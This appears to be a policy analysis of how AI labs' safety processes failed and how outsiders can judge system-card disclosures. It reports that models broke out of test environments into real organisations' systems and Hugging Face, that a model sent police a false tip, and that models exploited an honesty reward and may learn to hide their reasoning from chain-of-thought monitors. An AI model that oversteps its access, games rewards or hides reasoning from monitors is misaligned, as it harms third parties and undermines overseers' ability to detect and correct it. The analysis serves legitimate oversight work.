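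Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that in the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic disclosed an error that had exposed the model's reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had missed a separate, much larger error in the same model. A reader of the card could easily have concluded that the company checked closely for such errors. Admitting a small error is good evidence of a lab's honesty but weak evidence that it has found all of its errors.

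The larger error probably went unnoticed for some time, since Anthropic was already testing an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) traces the exposure to several misconfigurations in the software that sets and scores training tasks. By spring, the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and opportunities for reward hacking.

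Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false positives and left flawed environments in training. Analysts in the Hannover course also had to decide which violations were real. A lab can therefore perform a review step as declared and still fail to remove the fault.

Other parts of Anthropic's monitoring worked better. In February, staff noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to an imagined reviewer and exploiting a reward meant to encourage honesty, so they undid three days of training. Staff could see these habits in the transcripts, but a leak in the reward code can leave every transcript looking normal, so someone has to inspect the code or its inputs to find it.

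### OpenAI's disclosure a month later

OpenAI announced on X on 8 May 2026 that it had found "a limited amount of accidental CoT grading which affected released models", according to a copy of the post at traeai. Before publishing its full analysis, OpenAI shared a draft with outside researchers, who report this in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

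The system cards of the time gave readers little reason to suspect such an error. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) has a long section on chains of thought, which OpenAI updated on 24 April, two weeks before the announcement. In that section, OpenAI reports how well a monitor can infer a model's misbehaviour from its reasoning, but does not mention that any grader had seen its models' reasoning during training.

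GPT-5.4 Thinking was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking and slightly easier than GPT-5.2 Thinking. It did substantially worse than GPT-5 Thinking in two groups of tests. OpenAI read samples by hand and concluded that much of the decline probably came from flaws in the tests. In one group, for example, the monitor often flagged reasoning as suspicious when the answer grader checked for a more specific failure. OpenAI said it would leave out both groups until it had fixed them.

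This explanation is plausible, and OpenAI gives enough detail for others to dispute it. But accidental grading can also make a model harder to monitor, and readers who do not know whether it happened cannot weigh it against the other explanations. A good score on these tests also does not show that the lab followed its rule, because a model might score well even if a grader had seen some of its reasoning.

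OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.4 Thinking could control its own reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. The model succeeded in only 0.3% of cases when the reasoning was 10,000 characters long. A model with so little control would probably struggle to hide its intentions from a monitor.

OpenAI has also added the results of its full set of monitoring tests to the existing cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5 Thinking and o3. This makes the models easier to compare, but the cards no longer match what readers saw at release.

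Even specialists had not suspected a problem. In its post about Anthropic, apparently written before OpenAI's announcement, Redwood Research applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its training from shaping the chain of thought, citing how openly OpenAI's models describe their intention to misbehave. Redwood was inferring the training process from the models' behaviour, a method that could miss a small amount of accidental grading.

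### Was it a declared rule?

These errors count as deviations only if the labs had declared that they would keep graders away from the reasoning. OpenAI stated the clearest rule in its May announcement: "we avoid penalizing misaligned reasoning during RL". Read literally, this rule would still allow a grader to reward short or tidy reasoning. But OpenAI calls the grading it found accidental, so it evidently meant to avoid more than the rule covers.

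Dragan and Popa of Google present the training run as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Their post describes both the rule and the exception, so it does not show that Google had adopted the rule before the run.

Anthropic's position on training on chains of thought has changed over time. Graders also saw Claude Opus 4's reasoning. Redwood Research attributes this to unclear priorities, because Anthropic seems not to have decided whether it wanted to avoid such training. It credits Anthropic and METR with clarifying the matter afterwards. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had "attempted to avoid any direct influences" on the reasoning text during reinforcement learning. In August it called such training "something we work hard to avoid".

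The same event therefore belongs in different classes for different models. Most Mythos Preview episodes were unaffected, so Anthropic performed the step, but differently from how it had intended. For Opus 4, there was no clear step to depart from. Anthropic published its intention for Mythos Preview only when it reported the failure, so a critic can hold the company to that stated aim but not to an earlier public promise.

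A rule against grading a model's reasoning would also address only part of the problem. Anthropic's newer models are first trained on transcripts from earlier Claude models, and Anthropic discloses that some models early in this chain had incentives to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. A new model could inherit the habit of leaving out such content even if no grader saw its own reasoning.

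### Redwood's criticism and its caveat

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after the smaller error in Opus 4.6. If a lab cannot be sure that training is going as planned, its safety assessments become untrustworthy. Redwood expects such errors to become more common as labs hand more development work to AI.

It also argues that the larger error was cheap to find. In what it calls wild speculation about how Anthropic works inside, it estimates that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few hours of work. Preventing most such errors would have taken perhaps two weeks of one person's time. One method it suggests is to look at 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received. If a share *f* of samples contains exposed reasoning, the chance that at least one turns up among *n* random samples is

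1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If an error affects 8% of samples, as in Mythos Preview, an inspector who reads 100 samples has a more than 99.9% chance of seeing it, and would see about eight examples. If an error affects 0.01% of samples, the chance is only 1%, and the inspector would have to read about 30,000 samples for a 95% chance. The criticism is therefore strong for the larger error but much weaker for the smaller one, as Redwood more or less acknowledges. The criticism also assumes that the inspector knows to look for exposed reasoning, which someone at Anthropic would have had to explain.

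Redwood suggests a test for rare errors that takes less work. A program can alter just the reasoning in a transcript and check whether the score changes. A lab could run this on far more samples than anyone could read.

Redwood notes in the post that Anthropic did not rely much on readable reasoning in its risk report, so protecting it was not a top priority. Redwood does not consider these incidents representative of Anthropic's safety work, and thinks the company tries harder with the more central parts of its safety plan. This seems fair, because a leak in the reward code is poor evidence about whether Anthropic ran its biological weapons tests properly. Two leaks are still decent evidence about how it was managing its training environments.

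A Redwood researcher also doubts that the accidents caused most of the harm. He guesses that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, mainly because they sometimes think in the visible answer, which graders are supposed to score. If he is right, Anthropic could prevent every such accident and still have models whose reasoning is hard to monitor.

### Test environments that were open to the internet

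Labs test a model's hacking skills by letting it attack practice systems, which they normally seal off from the internet so that the model can't reach anyone else's computers. In 2026 this step failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic, in different ways. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment and then broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Irregular, the security company that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex, supplied the evaluation environments. Because of a misunderstanding, Anthropic and Irregular both thought someone had disconnected the environments from the internet, when nobody had. The machines therefore had live internet access, although the instructions to the models stated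 that they had none.

Anthropic found the three incidents only because OpenAI disclosed its own on 21 July. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, and had identified the incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, about three months before. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it had managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

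The incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, which helps explain the delay. Anthropic later wrote that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. A random 10% sample of these runs would have had a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of including at least one of the six, and a 1% sample would have had a 6% chance. Checking before the test that the network was closed would have been much easier, and Anthropic lists this first among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

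The July review was also incomplete because it relied on an AI agent to find relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from tests that also had internet access. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

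The wider scan found all four known incidents, which is somewhat reassuring, but a scan that catches only 70% of incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time, so this one could have missed a few others.

Anthropic also had to withdraw part of its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that the real systems were part of a simulation. After a longer study, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had written. Anthropic was probably right to publish its first account quickly, six days after finding the incidents, but readers should treat early postmortems as provisional.

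All four incidents happened in tests that Anthropic regularly runs before a release, so some of the evidence was probably in its records when it wrote the system cards. In its June card, Anthropic described the behaviour of Mythos 5, one of the models involved, as roughly comparable to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. After the incidents, it wrote new tests for the kinds of behaviour it had seen, and Mythos 5 did so badly that Anthropic called it an outlier. The card may have described Anthropic's earlier tests accurately, but Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not warned it of a problem this severe.

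Anthropic now asks outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to check before every evaluation that their environment is isolated, to tell the model what is off limits, and to monitor each run as it happens. A dated record of each check would be useful, particularly where two companies share responsibility for a step.

### The false tip to the police

In another test, Anthropic intended the model to use live websites. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a police form for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model submitted a made-up tip.

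In this case, the limits on what the model could do failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data, buy things or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model had to decide by itself whether a false murder tip was "destructive", the kind of question that also comes up in safety frameworks.

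According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic did not discover until 28 September that its model had sent a tip to the police during a test, and it disclosed this on 9 October. The police had received the tip as spam and had not investigated it, but they called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's July review began five days after the model sent the tip, but it covered cybersecurity tests and so would not have included this one. After finding the tip, the company turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

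### How long detection took

The table compares how long each fault went unnoticed and what readers could have learned from the documents available at the time.

| Case | Intended step | Fault began | Found | Delay | What led to the discovery | Release documents at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | None for sycophancy | 24 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 3 days | User feedback and early usage | No card, thin release notes |
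| Opus 4.6, smaller error | Keep reasoning from graders | Mostly near the end of training | Before the card came out | Short | Unclear | Disclosed in the card |
| Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Keep reasoning from graders | Probably by early 2026 | By 7 April 2026 | Probably months | Unclear | Brief mention for Mythos Preview, no warning for the other two |
| OpenAI's released models | Keep reasoning from graders | Before release | By 8 May 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | No mention in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card's section on reasoning |
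| Google's small training run | Keep reasoning from graders | Unclear | By 13 October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | None needed, since Google released no model from it |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | Seal off the test environment | From April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About 3 months for the earliest | OpenAI's disclosure | No warning |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Seal off the test environment | January 2026 | August 2026 | 6 to 8 months | Preparing records for METR | No warning |
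| False police tip | Limit actions on live websites | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days | Anthropic's own logs | None, since the test was not for a release |

OpenAI found the sycophancy within days because millions of people were using the model and could see it. But nobody outside a lab can see what a reward program receives or whether a test machine is online.

Routine checks did not find the open test environments. Anthropic found three of the incidents because a competitor had published its own failure, and the fourth because an outside organisation was due to examine its records. If neither had happened, the January incident might still be undiscovered. Anthropic could find it only because it had kept the transcripts, which supports requiring labs to preserve such records.

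The lab disclosed the fault in a card at release in only two entries, those about Opus 4.6's smaller error and Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported Opus 4.6's larger error in the documents for Mythos Preview, so a reader who wants to know how Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 also has to read the risk report for its successor. A check of any release should therefore stay open for at least several months and include the documents for later models.

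## What silence in a document proves, and why these sources mislead

When labs discovered process failures after a release, the documents from the time usually hadn't mentioned them. But release documents also omit many steps that went as planned. How much an omission from a system card should worry a reader depends mainly on how often the lab reports the steps it performs.

### From silence to a probability

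Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this precise. Suppose a reader thinks, before opening the documents, that a lab performs a declared step with probability *p*. If the lab performs the step, it mentions it with probability *r*. If the lab skips the step, it leaves it unmentioned with probability *u*. When the reader finds nothing about the step, the probability that the lab skipped it is

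(1 − *p*) × *u* / ((1 − *p*) × *u* + *p* × (1 − *r*))

In the invented figures below, a lab declares 100 steps and performs 80 of them (*p* = 0.8). It doesn't mention 19 of the 20 steps it skips (*u* = 0.95), and it either admits skipping the other one or wrongly claims to have performed it.

| | Lab mentions 50% of performed steps | Lab mentions 95% of performed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Performed but unmentioned | 40 | 4 |
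| Skipped and unmentioned | 19 | 19 |
| Chance that an unmentioned step is a skipped one | 19/59, or 32% | 19/23, or 83% |

The lab in each column skips 20 steps. When the lab that discloses less doesn't mention a step, the chance that it skipped the step rises only from 20% to 32%, so the step probably took place. For the other lab, the chance rises to 83%.

A duty to report can turn the first situation into the second, because a lab that performed a step then has no good reason to leave it out. California's law relies partly on this. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check. A duty to report may also persuade some labs to admit what they skipped. If labs admitted half of the skipped steps, there would still be a 71% chance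 that a step the document doesn't mention was skipped.

A duty to disclose makes silence stronger evidence only for the steps it covers. OpenAI promised to publish its findings with each frontier release, so a missing cybersecurity test would be fairly strong evidence that something had gone wrong. It did not promise to publish its internal committee's approval of a threat model, so the absence of that approval from the GPT-5.3-Codex card is weak evidence of anything.

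Readers rarely know *r*, but they can estimate it roughly from a lab's earlier cards. Suppose a lab mentioned a step in each of its last five cards and leaves it out of the sixth. Laplace's rule of succession adds one imaginary mention and one imaginary omission to the five mentions, which gives *r* = 6/7, or 86%. With the other figures unchanged, the chance that the lab skipped the step is then about 62%. The estimate assumes that the lab performed the step all five times and has not changed its template since.

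### Real rates from medical trials

Medical researchers have replaced some of these invented numbers with real ones by comparing a clinical trial's published paper with its protocol, the detailed plan for the trial. *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* (Soares, Daniels and colleagues, 2004) made this comparison for 56 trials by the Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a cancer research organisation.

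| Step | Trials that included it | Papers that reported it | Chance that the trial lacked it if the paper was silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment: staff cannot foresee which treatment the next patient will get | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| Intention-to-treat analysis: patients count in the group they were assigned to, whatever treatment they received | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| Sample size calculation: researchers work out in advance how many patients they need | 76% | 16% | 29% |

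The last column is not in the study. It follows from the other two if each trial had one paper and no paper reported a step that the trial lacked. When a paper didn't mention a sample size calculation, the chance that the trial lacked one rose only from 24% to 29%, so silence was almost useless as evidence. For intention-to-treat analysis, the chance rose from 17% to 55%. Both results come from the same organisation's trials, so a reader who assumes that a document reports every step at the same rate will be badly wrong about some of them.

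The study probably makes the trials look somewhat better than they were. Soares and colleagues relied mainly on protocols, which describe the declared process, and staff may have skipped some of the planned steps. The trials also came from a single research group, whose decades of experience are not typical.

*Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols* (2005) found a less encouraging result in 102 trials approved by ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg. In 96 of them, the published paper left it unclear whether the researchers had concealed the allocation. The protocol showed adequate concealment in only 15 of those 96 trials and was also unclear in 80. Under looser criteria, the protocol showed adequate concealment for 33 of 83 unclear papers (40%). An outsider who gets to read a lab's internal Safeguards Report may likewise find that this longer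 document also lacks the fact missing from the public one.

The medical review *Dietary Supplements and Oxidative Stress Management in Young Adults Following Intensive Exercise* coded allocation concealment as "not specified" in half of the studies, and warned that this did not confirm that the concealment had been inadequate. Similarly, when a document doesn't report a step in a safety framework, that doesn't confirm that the lab skipped it.

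### When a lab only asserts that it performed a step

The same rule works for a bare assertion. Let *f* be the probability that a lab claims to have performed a step that it skipped. If the reader finds a claim and nothing to check it with, the probability that the lab performed the step is

*p* × *r* / (*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

A bare assertion is good evidence only if a lab that skipped the step would rarely make it. With the invented figures for the less talkative lab and *f* = 5%, there are 40 true claims for every false one, so a claim raises the probability that the lab did the step from 80% to 98%. If *f* is 40%, there are 40 true claims for every eight false ones, and the probability rises only to 83%.

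Legal penalties for false statements should reduce *f*, but only when the writer knows the truth. *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2009) reports telephone interviews with researchers who had described their trials as randomised, asking how they had assigned patients to treatments. Of the 2,235 trials whose authors answered, only 207 (9.3%) were really randomised. (The paper's headline figure of 6.8% also counts trials whose authors could not be reached or refused to answer.) Most of the false claims were honest errors. In 1,913 cases the authors had misunderstood what randomisation requires, while in 115 they knew they had not done it.

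AI labs surely do much better than 9%, because their staff design the tests they write about. But they make the same kind of mistake. For example, Anthropic and its contractor each wrongly believed that someone had disconnected a test environment from the internet.

All the trials in the study that tested drugs not yet on the market were properly randomised. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the Chinese drug regulator, which had to approve each of these trials in advance. The sample probably included few such trials, and companies with regulatory experience may have run better trials anyway. Still, the result suggests that a claim is more credible if somebody with authority has examined the plan behind it.

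### Which projects get written up, and by whom

The model wrongly treats each document as a fair sample of a lab's work. Politowski and colleagues concede that all 20 games in the 2016 survey had reached the market. A team that never shipped anything probably had a worse process than the average postmortem suggests.

For AI labs, the bias can go either way. Labs write system cards for models they release, so there was no card for the research model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face. But a model that a lab shelved because it failed a safety test would have no card either, and the decision to shelve it would be the best evidence that the lab's process works. Outside reports can have a similar gap. Companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) could withdraw at any point for any reason, so the report could cover only companies that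 were willing to stay in.

Authors also protect themselves, which nearly always makes the process look better than it was, even when they are honest. Washburn and colleagues relate that the developers of *Zack Zero* had no proper office and listed this among the things that went right, because it had forced them to communicate and organise their tasks better. They may well have been right, but a count of problems would miss the lack of an office, just as it would miss the mini-crunches on *Reckoning*.

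The self-driving car company Cruise made a much more serious omission after one of its cars struck a pedestrian in October 2023 and dragged her roughly 20 feet. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) reports that Cruise publicly suggested the car had stopped on impact and did not disclose the dragging. The public got the full account only after California had suspended the company's permit. Nobody would ordinarily ask whether a car that hit someone had also dragged her, and readers of a system card likewise have trouble noticing omissions they have no reason to imagine.

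Labs can also leave out whole tests. If a lab runs ten tests and publishes only the seven with good results, every statement in the card may still be true. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting AI tests, therefore asks labs how they deal with unreported evaluations (the "file-drawer problem"). It also asks whether they tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results.

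### What lawyers and security staff take out

Lawyers have good reasons to discourage specific promises. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, describe how investors sued Cruise and its owner, General Motors, over statements about Cruise's cars. The court let them sue over "Level 4 autonomy", which an engineering standard defines, but not over "fully driverless", which it thought investors would take to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. The lawyers advise companies to watch for words such as "all", "every" and "fully" in statements to investors, and to prefer plain, nontechnical language in public because it is harder to measure against a definition. They add that courts often treat general statements about safety as puffery, advertising talk that nobody can sue over.

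This is sensible advice for the client, but outsiders need those words to check a promise. A lab that follows the advice will have fewer visible deviations without changing what it does. The advice also includes documenting the factual basis of each AI-related claim before making it, which would help outsiders in the long run because it would at least leave a record for an investigator to find.

Legal caution can also lead a lab to keep a whole plan private. Scott, in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*, reports that the organisation Guidelight graded five labs on their published plans for containing a model that acts against its maker. OpenAI came first with three points out of five, and Meta showed no evidence of a plan. Scott also reports a lawyer's warning to TechCrunch that a promise that is too specific can become a deceptive-marketing claim if the lab breaks it.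 He still concludes that a lab without a public plan is "winging it", a phrase from Guidelight's chief scientist, Steven Adler. Some of these labs may be, but if lawyers tell labs not to publish such plans, *r* is low, and the lack of a published plan is weak evidence that no plan exists.

Documents that labs share privately are also subject to this pressure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) notes that a court can compel the disclosure of board minutes and incident reports once a company has shared them, which may make companies reluctant to share them. It also predicts that some employees will censor themselves when an outside assessor is present.

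Security is a better reason to leave things out, because a full description of a safeguard can help people defeat it. But these omissions hide weaknesses more than strengths, so on balance they too make a process look better. Readers usually can't tell whether a detail was left out because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. METR let the companies in its risk report redact non-public information about themselves, and noted a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

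METR was more forthcoming about its evaluation of GPT-5. In an online comment, Sato, who worked on the evaluation, listed what METR had redacted: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report shared with OpenAI. Sato added that none of this affected the conclusions. Readers have to trust that judgement, but with a list like this they can at least see where the gaps are, without any secrets being revealed.

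### Errors nobody knew about, vague words and later edits

A lab cannot report a failure that it has not noticed. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI's models were on the open internet for several days before the company realised. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reports that staff failed for weeks to notice what OpenAI's systems had begun to do in cybersecurity tests that spring. The two periods may be measured from different events. Either way, documents written before staff noticed would have omitted the failure even if the lab was honest, and a duty to report would not have changed that. Such omissions always make the lab look better, and the effect is largest at the labs that monitor least.

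Vague wording also favours the lab, because it turns possible violations into disputes about meaning. In the frameworks that Charnock and colleagues quote, Anthropic promises outside testing "as appropriate", Google DeepMind uses it "as appropriate", and OpenAI arranges it "when available and feasible". If one of these companies released a model without outside testing, a critic would first have to prove that a test had been appropriate or feasible. Stelling and colleagues marked Google DeepMind down for only "aiming" to tell governments about a model that reaches a critical level and poses a material risk to public safety. Google DeepMind scored 43% for the transparency of its test results, and Anthropic scored 77%.

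According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and explain little about the methods. By some analyses, the quality of this reporting has declined.

Labs also revise documents after a release. Samadi (2026), in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, notes that OpenAI's move from fixed files to web pages made cards easier to update but harder to cite and to preserve in their earlier form. Correcting an error is better than leaving it in place, but revision usually makes a lab look better informed at release than it was. *Evaluation Cards* proposes a timeline of when a lab ran each test, when it released the results and who received them, which would solve most of the problem.

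### How far two readers agree

Readers make mistakes as well. Two people who code the same card may disagree about whether a vague paragraph counts as an assertion or as nothing at all. The percentage of steps on which they agree is a poor measure of this, because they would agree on many steps by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of steps the coders agree on, and *p*ₑ is the share they would agree on if each assigned labels at random at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

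Suppose two coders go through 40 declared steps, again with invented results.

| | Second coder: reported | Second coder: unreported |
|---|---|---|
| **First coder: reported** | 24 | 5 |
| **First coder: unreported** | 3 | 8 |

The two coders agree on 32 of 40 steps, or 80%. The first labels 72.5% of the steps as reported and the second 67.5%. By chance, both would choose "reported" for 0.725 × 0.675 = 48.9% of the steps and "unreported" for 0.275 × 0.325 = 8.9%, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 57.9%. Kappa is (0.800 − 0.579) / (1 − 0.579), or about 0.53, which researchers usually call moderate. The study that scored 16 companies on their White House commitments had 75.6% agreement, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.51 if both scorers gave points at the average rate.

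Kappa can also be alarmingly low when a label is rare, even if the coders mostly agree. Suppose two coders agree that 35 steps are reported and one is unreported, but disagree on another four, with each coder marking two of those as reported. They agree on 90% of the steps, but kappa is only 0.28, so it is best to publish the whole table.

Much better agreement is possible. *Assessment of adherence to the CONSORT statement for quality of reports* checked whether the abstracts of medical trials mention certain steps, and kappa was at least 0.82 for the items on trial quality. *The quality of reporting of RCTs* reported a kappa of 1 on three items. For one of these, the coders looked for any method on a short list of acceptable ones, such as sealed and numbered envelopes. A coder of system cards could use similar definitions, for example counting a safeguard as having a pass mark only if the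 card contains a number and a statement of what happens below it. Coders can still agree perfectly on a poor definition.

Random coding errors tend to inflate the counts of rare categories. If 5 of 100 steps are truly unreported and a coder mislabels one step in ten, the coder will label about 14 as unreported, most of them wrongly. The count of six unreported steps for GPT-5.3-Codex comes from a single coding, so it could easily change by one or two.

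### Do candid labs look worst?

Critics who look for faults mainly in what labs publish will find the most in the labs that publish most. The evidence against Grok Code Fast 1 came from xAI's own card, and Redwood Research could criticise Anthropic's training errors in detail because Anthropic had described them. A lab that sees a competitor criticised this way may publish less next time.

The objection applies to simple counts of admitted failures, but a range avoids most of the problem. For example, two labs might each declare 50 steps and skip 10.

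| | Candid lab | Reticent lab |
|---|---|---|
| Performed steps that it reports | 38 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Skipped steps that it admits | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Unreported steps | 4 | 29 |
| Possible number of skipped steps | 8 to 12 | 1 to 30 |

Nobody can rank the two labs on this evidence, because the reticent lab may have skipped as many as 30 steps. A headline that compares eight failures with one makes the candid lab look far worse. The lower end of each range is the number of failures a lab has admitted, and the width is the number of steps whose status readers have to guess. For the 17 steps in the GPT-5.3-Codex comparison, the range is one to seven if we accept OpenAI's unsupported assertions and the stricter reading of the disputed clause on internal use.

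Journalists and rival companies will probably go on quoting the lower number, so candid labs will still be at some disadvantage. A reporting duty that applies to every lab would reduce that disadvantage, because labs could no longer gain by staying quiet. Without such a duty, critics can help by judging a failure less harshly when the lab admits it than when someone else discovers it.

### Does strict reading teach labs to promise less?

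A lab can also avoid violations by removing its promises, and some evidence suggests that labs do this. Axios reported in July 2026 that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". xAI removed the limit on dishonesty from its framework after breaking it.

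It is less clear that strict readers caused this. Anthropic said it dropped its commitment to pause because of competition, and a company that expects a promise to hurt its business has a motive to drop it even if nobody is checking. The institute's reviewers also think stated commitments are an unreliable guide to actual safety at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. If they are right, outsiders lose less than they might think when a promise disappears. They lose no protection if the lab was willing to keep the promise only while nobody read it closely.

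Critics can still reduce the incentive. They can assess the framework as well as the conduct, as Stelling and colleagues did, so that a lab which deletes a commitment loses on the first what it gains on the second. They can also record the date of each deletion and distinguish harmless departures from dangerous ones. For example, OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes in a biology test served the purpose of the declared step. A critic who called it a broken promise would give OpenAI's lawyers a good argument for writing "as appropriate" next time. The objection seems to me correct when it is applied to pedantic readings like that one.

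### Which lessons from software carry over

Several habits of software researchers transfer easily to the study of AI labs, because they don't depend on how many projects there are or what the projects build. These researchers investigate a flagged violation before believing it, keep old versions of each rule, leave the cause blank when a company hasn't given one, and trust logs over memories.

Statistical methods from software research work less well for AI labs because only a handful of companies train the most capable models, whereas Felidré and colleagues had 1,270 projects. If somebody checked ten releases thoroughly and found no violation, the true rate of violations could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten clean releases in a row would happen about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰). This calculation assumes that the releases are independent, but those of a single lab share staff,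 templates and a framework, so ten of them provide less information than ten unrelated projects. A study also can't keep labs anonymous, as Gunawi and colleagues could with cloud services, because any reader would recognise a lab from a description of its model.

The software researchers' relaxed attitude to deviations is also hard to justify for AI labs. If a small team leaves a build broken for three weeks, its few users wait. A lab that skips a test for dangerous abilities might put out many releases without harm before one causes a disaster on the scale its own framework describes, and an average over many releases would hide that one.

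High stakes justify acting on weaker evidence, but not claiming more than the evidence supports. If answering a question takes a lab an hour and an undetected skip could lose it a thousand hours, the question is worth asking whenever the chance of a skip is above 0.1%. A 32% chance is therefore more than enough to justify asking, but far too low to justify an accusation.

A good question is also specific and asked early. *Quality of randomized controlled trials of new generation antidepressants and antipsychotics* describes telephone calls to researchers who had published Chinese trials of psychiatric drugs. They often gave replies such as "I don't remember clearly, but I suppose so", and their trials had to be rated as unclear. A lab's staff will remember more a week after a release than a year later, and "On what date did the committee receive the report?" is harder to answer vaguely than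 "Did you follow your framework?"

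## Checks that do not depend on the lab's own account

A lab's answer to a question about its process is still the lab's own account. Outsiders learn more from material the lab did not write for the public, such as unredacted reports, committee minutes, a model's raw reasoning or computer logs. Some labs now let outsiders see such material, but they usually choose the outsiders and set the terms, so few of these checks are fully independent.

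### Redwood's review of OpenAI's analysis

OpenAI investigated its accidental grading of chains of thought and concluded that the error probably had not made the models much harder to monitor. It shared an early draft of this analysis with Redwood Research, whose reviewer could discuss it with OpenAI's staff. The draft left out information that the reviewer needed to judge key claims. OpenAI included answers to the most important questions in the final version.

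OpenAI's two main arguments were that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' results on a test of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the same result, but did not do so for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood mostly agreed. It wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about the affected models. Its main objection was that a very small effect on the graders could still matter in a very long training run. Suppose that GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and that the grader gave it a lower score only in those. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the model's episodes, so the share of all episodes with this penalty would be

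1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

or 15 in a million. OpenAI's comparison of graders could not detect so small a difference, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning such goals. Redwood's own figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a slip in the arithmetic. The correct figure weakens the objection somewhat, because it depends on the penalised training being large compared with published experiments. Redwood itself put the chance that the model had learned to hide something of this kind at only about 3%.

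OpenAI could narrow the question by revealing how much reinforcement learning it used, but it treats this as commercially sensitive. Its staff told Redwood they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share why. Redwood concluded that the analysis looks reasonable to a reader who gives OpenAI the benefit of the doubt, but would not convince one who suspects the company of presenting evidence selectively.

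A review like this can test whether a lab's conclusion follows from its evidence. But Redwood worked from a draft and conversations rather than the training records, so it could not confirm that OpenAI found every episode in which a grader saw the reasoning.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR has had more access at Anthropic. In October 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk (METR, 2025), the risk that a model's own actions contribute to a later catastrophe. It received drafts with and without redactions.

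METR repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had redacted five passages from the public report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), publishing them would have had a downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. Readers could not have determined this from the public version.

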